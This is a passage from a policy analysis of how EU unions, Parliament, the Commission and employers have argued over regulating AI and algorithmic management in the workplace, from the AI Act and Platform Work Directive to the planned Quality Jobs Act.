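The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The stated reason was overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change concerns physical safety and does not affect the rules on hiring and monitoring tools.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the ETUC's objection. It describes a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person, and which keeps no record that would show why. The AI Act has rules on data quality, cybersecurity and quality management for such systems, but the Machinery Regulation so far has no equivalent AI-specific rules. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Act could already prevent duplicate paperwork, and that legal requirements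 are still needed even if manufacturers use AI Act standards in the meantime. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline.

Their complaint about a two-year gap is only partly convincing. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the rules would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed under the Act. The content of the replacement rules is a better reason for concern. The Commission must carry over the technical requirements and several duties of manufacturers, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. An employer would then have no duty under the AI Act to tell a forklift driver that the brake relies on AI, although existing rights to information and consultation would still apply.

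## How did the unions come to demand a separate law on AI at work?

The idea seems to have come from the unions' research institute, the European Trade Union Institute. In 2021, while the ETUC was still trying to amend the AI Act, the institute's Aída Ponce Del Castillo argued that AI in employment needed its own directive. The ETUC took up the demand in December 2022. By late 2026 the Commission was preparing a Quality Jobs Act, an employment law initiative with a planned chapter on algorithmic management, which means using any software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate work or make other decisions about workers.

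### Union positions in mid-2021

Two of the ETUC's member federations responded to the Commission's proposal in June 2021, and neither asked for a separate law. UNI Europa's *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021) shares some wording with the ETUC's 2021 position, including the phrase "part of the mandatory compliance obligations", so the two organisations may have worked from the same draft. UNI Europa was more specific about what unions should get. It wanted their representatives to receive an AI tool's raw results by gender, age, ethnicity and regional accent, so that they could check for bias themselves. It also wanted them to negotiate output targets, such as the average length of a call in a contact centre. It wanted a public body to assess AI systems, so that vendors would not choose and pay their own assessors.

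UNI Europa also called for revising EU labour law on health and safety and working conditions, which was the closest either federation came to demanding a separate law.

The education unions' federation, ETUCE (2021), was friendlier to the draft. It adopted its position on 7 June, the day Schömann wrote to members of Parliament, and welcomed the high-risk label for AI in education. It wanted a ban on tools designed to replace teachers, and free training for staff. It asked that the AI Board regularly consult unions and employers in education, whereas the ETUC wanted unions to help govern the Board.

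Ponce Del Castillo (2021), in the policy brief *The AI Regulation*, concluded that amendments would not be enough. She argued that a law focused on high-risk uses leaves most other uses unevaluated and so authorises them in practice. For the high-risk uses, she thought internal control favoured technology providers.

Brave New Europe's *Calls for new EU Directive to protect workers from AI* reports on a webinar on 9 July 2021 where she described the directive she wanted. It would make employers responsible for keeping AI from infringing workers' privacy and safety, and let workers contest automated decisions. It would ban surveillance that profiles workers' biology, emotions and behaviour. It would also put humans "in command" of algorithms, and she wanted those humans to include workers' representatives as well as managers. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, agreed that the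 AI Act was "disappointing" on workers' rights. But he warned that even existing rights were very difficult to enforce, a problem a new directive would not solve by itself.

The ETUC's 2022 resolution cites three works by Ponce Del Castillo, though not her policy brief, and its passage on AI literacy closely follows her 2022 article for Social Europe. She therefore probably influenced the call for a directive, but this is not proven.

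### The legal argument of 2022

On 6 December 2022 the ETUC's Executive Committee declared in a resolution that the AI Act was "not suitable for regulating use of AI in the workplace". The ETUC (2022) based this judgement on the Act's weak protection, which it had also criticised in 2021, and on a new objection to the Act's legal basis. It called for a *lex specialis*, a special law for one field that takes precedence over a general one. It also kept asking for changes to the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council were still amending. It wanted third-party assessment, now with union involvement, and safeguards for national labour law.

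The legal argument starts from Article 114 of the EU treaty, the internal market provision on which the AI Act is based. The article's second paragraph excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons". The ETUC said this would not matter in a simple product safety law. But the Commission's draft also regulated how organisations use AI, and its first recital referred to preventing member states from restricting that use unless the regulation allowed it. The ETUC feared that the Act could not give workers strong rights but could override the ones they had under national law.

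De Stefano had already raised this danger on Wolters Kluwer's blog, and UNI Europa had raised it in June 2021, citing Spain's law on algorithmic transparency and German co-determination. The worry was reasonable in 2022, before Article 2(11) of the final Act largely settled it.

The legal basis of an EU law depends mainly on its central purpose, so an internal market law based on Article 114 can contain some secondary provisions on workers. The final AI Act obliges employers to inform workers, and the ETUC itself asked in 2021 for the same law to include consultation duties. The claim that Article 114 rules out workers' rights "by definition" therefore goes too far. The ETUC's argument is stronger when limited to laws chiefly about workers' rights, which would need a different legal basis.

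The ETUC proposed basing the law on Article 153, which lets the EU adopt directives setting minimum standards on matters such as working conditions, health and safety, and informing and consulting workers. A law on that basis would also give the unions the formal consultation they did not get on the AI Act.

Article 153 has limits too, as it excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike, and requires member states to agree unanimously on co-determination measures. The ETUC wanted to require employers to get union agreement for some monitoring tools, and a government opposed to that could argue that the unanimity rule applies. The resolution does not discuss this problem.

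### What the ETUC wanted in the directive

The directive would cover all algorithmic systems that process workers' personal data or affect them in the employment relationship, whether or not the software counts as AI. A simple program that flags anyone who arrives late three times is probably outside the final AI Act but would fall under the directive.

| Demand in 2022 | Earlier ETUC position |
|---|---|
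| A separate directive, also covering software without AI | New |
| Outside conformity assessment under the AI Act | Continues 2021, with union involvement added |
| Information, consultation and participation | Continues 2021, with a right to review systems regularly and demand changes |
| Impact assessment by the employer | New |
| Outside experts at the employer's expense | New |
| Bans on intrusive tools | Extends the 2020 resolution |
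| Decisions by humans | Makes the general 2021 demand for human control much more specific |
| AI literacy | Continues 2021, with employer-funded training for representatives |

The resolution leaves out some of the 2021 demands, including those to exclude workplace AI from sandboxes and give unions a role in governing the AI Board.

In its resolution, the ETUC wants employers to assess a system's effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality before introducing it, with the "full involvement" of unions and workers' representatives. Employers would repeat the rights and equality assessment regularly. This fills a gap in the 2021 position, because a workplace assessment can examine how the employer uses a tool. But the ETUC had rejected self-assessment by vendors because they aren't neutral, and neither are employers. Elsewhere in the resolution, it asks for an "independent"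 assessment of the same subjects but doesn't explain how the two assessments would relate.

Under the ETUC's proposal, employers would have to explain what data a system uses, who can see them, which jobs it affects and whether it creates new health risks. Workers' representatives could have full access to the data and appoint outside experts at the employer's expense. Without such help, a works council in a warehouse could receive hundreds of pages of documentation and not understand them. The ETUC did not limit the cost or exempt small firms, although it accepted some national flexibility.

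The ETUC wanted to bar employers from using algorithmic monitoring unless they proved a justified interest and a collective or company agreement allowed it. This would give workers' representatives a veto, which goes well beyond existing EU consultation rights. Taken literally, the demand would stop a small delivery firm with no union or works council from tracking its vans by software, even for a good reason, because it would have nobody to sign an agreement with. The ETUC also wanted outright bans on certain highly intrusive systems, especially those that make predictions about workers, such as whether they will join a union.

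The ETUC wanted to prohibit fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship. If software gave a manager a list of the ten slowest warehouse workers to dismiss, the manager would have to decide by transparent criteria agreed with the workers' side, and could not simply cite the list as the reason. The directive would also protect a manager who rejected the software's advice. This is one of the resolution's better ideas, since a manager who fears blame for overruling the system has little reason to do so.

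### From platform work to all workplaces

The Commission had already proposed rules of this kind for one group of workers in its 2021 draft of the Platform Work Directive. The ETUC wanted to build on them, although its resolution at one point names the "Posting of Worker Directive", apparently by mistake. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2831, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

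According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive's rules on algorithmic management give people who work through platforms the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or terminate someone's account. Article 13 comes close to the ETUC's demand for paid experts, but a platform has to pay only if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned and the cost is proportionate.

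The directive covers only platform work, so a food courier can use these rights after an app blocks her account, but a supermarket cashier cannot use them when scheduling software cuts her hours.

In a March 2025 resolution, the ETUC again called for a directive and described the platform rules as "a strong foundation" for one covering all workplaces. It wanted workers and their representatives to be able to overturn AI decisions as well as challenge them. It also condemned the Commission's February plan to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, arguing that this would make it harder for victims of biased hiring tools or workplace accidents to get redress.

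### Parliament's vote and the Quality Jobs Act

On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, according to Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It used a procedure called a legislative initiative because it cannot propose laws itself. The Commission then has three months to say what it will do or give reasons for refusing, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*.

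The European Parliament chose Article 153 and Article 16 (on data protection) as legal bases, and took its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive. It wanted employers to inform all affected workers in writing, and to inform job applicants when they apply. The ETUC's 2021 proposals had largely left out applicants.

Parliament wanted the law to treat any new system or update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time as likely to bring the "substantial changes" that trigger the existing duty to consult. This recommendation is important because it would prevent many disputes. But employers would only have to consult, so unions would not get the veto over monitoring that the ETUC had sought in 2022.

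Parliament also attached the conditions that the Commission first carry out an impact assessment and test the effects on competitiveness and small firms, and that it avoid duplicating existing law.

On the day of the vote, the ETUC called for a dedicated directive within the Quality Jobs Act, in a statement on industriAll Europe's website. Its list of demands was:

- human command of AI systems, with a right for workers to overturn automated decisions
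- clear information about systems, and access to relevant data for workers' representatives
- mandatory union involvement
- a ban on intrusive practices such as processing personal or psychological data unrelated to work
- risk assessments before use, and accountability for harm
- measures against market concentration

The last item concerns competition policy, so it would be somewhat out of place in an employment directive. The list does not explicitly include employer-funded experts, a prominent demand in 2022.

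Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in September 2025. As a social policy initiative, it went through two rounds of formal consultation. Twelve trade unions and 22 employer organisations took part in the first, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered five areas, with algorithmic management listed first. The Commission wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring.

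In its reaction, published on industriAll Europe's website, the ETUC said the Commission had picked the right issues but was too ready to consider guidance or awareness campaigns instead of legislation. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. A chapter on AI in a broad employment law would be separate from the AI Act, but opponents of other chapters, such as the one on subcontracting, could delay it.

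Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November, in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped for adoption in early December. No adoption had been reported as of 5 December, so the text on algorithmic management and the ETUC's verdict on it were still to come. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would weaken the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

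A Commission proposal would only start the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from proposal to the deadline for member states to write it into national law. At the same pace, the new rules would reach workplaces around the end of 2031.

### The employers' case against a new law

Employers mostly argue that the EU already has enough rules. MLex's *Business groups urge EU lawmakers to reject call to regulate AI* (2025) reported that, five days before Parliament's vote, business associations and large employers urged members to reject the initiative because it "risks duplication and incoherence". Their statement, published by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025), called on the EU to implement and enforce existing law first. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also asked for the report to be rejected.

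Technology Industries of Finland's *AI at work* makes the argument in more detail. It points out that the GDPR already requires companies to tell workers what data they collect and how they use it, including in automated decisions, and that the AI Act already bans using AI to infer emotions at work.

BusinessEurope's objections are broader. In its contribution to the Commission's consultation, it considers job quality in Europe generally good and is more worried about labour shortages, skills and excessive regulation, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament.

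Employers also fought the idea in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body in which they sit alongside unions and other civil society groups. Their counter-opinion failed with 112 votes for, 136 against and 11 abstentions, a much closer result than in Parliament. The EESC (2026) returned to the subject in March 2026, when it adopted an opinion on how AI could strengthen workers' rights and job quality.

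The objection that a new law would duplicate existing ones is partly right. An employer that introduces a CV-ranking tool might have to inform people under the GDPR, the AI Act and the new law, and it would make sense for one notice to satisfy all three. EU health and safety law already requires employers to prevent risks in every aspect of work, which should include stress from software.

Existing law still leaves important gaps. As Aloisi and De Stefano argue, a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. A warehouse could tell its staff how it measures their speed and then set a pace that few can keep up. The AI Act does not cover tools outside its definition of AI, and Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that most of the tools in an OECD survey of employers were not AI. The call to enforce existing law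 first is also weak for now, because the AI Act's main rules for employers do not apply until December 2027.

### How common is algorithmic management?

Estimates of how many EU workers are managed by software differ between sources. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) cites a report by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. In that report, 19 per cent of EU workers said that software monitored their performance, 18 per cent that it allocated their tasks and 10 per cent that it set their working hours. Parliament's resolution gives higher figures, 26.5 per cent for monitoring and 27.4 per cent for task allocation. Both sources refer to the European Working Conditions Survey, but they may have counted different groups of workers.

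A Flash Eurobarometer survey of October 2026, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, found that 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps (the next size up) used AI or algorithmic management. The question also covered uses of AI other than managing staff, so the share of firms that manage staff by algorithm may be lower. Performance monitoring was named as a current application by 36 per cent. If that is a share of the firms using the technology, it comes to about 15 per cent of all firms surveyed.

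Even by the lower figures, algorithmic management has spread far beyond delivery apps, so it is hard to justify protecting only platform workers. The figures are less useful for deciding how strict a new law should be. Stan reports that 67 per cent of US firms in the OECD survey used software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in Europe, and attributes the gap to the law. Employers could take this as proof that existing European rules are enough, while unions could conclude that regulation works and should go further.

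Eurofound also associates performance monitoring with more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. This doesn't show that monitoring causes all of the harm, since employers may watch already stressful jobs more closely. Finunions, a union lobby office, acknowledges that algorithmic management can also make work more efficient and help with risk management.

The evidence for informing and consulting workers is better than the evidence for the ETUC's near-ban on monitoring. Parliament's resolution cites a survey in which only 18 per cent of workers said that their employer had explained its digital technologies in detail, including the drawbacks and workers' rights. Aloisi and De Stefano also point to an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The sample is small, and companies willing to join such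 an experiment may get on better with their staff than most.
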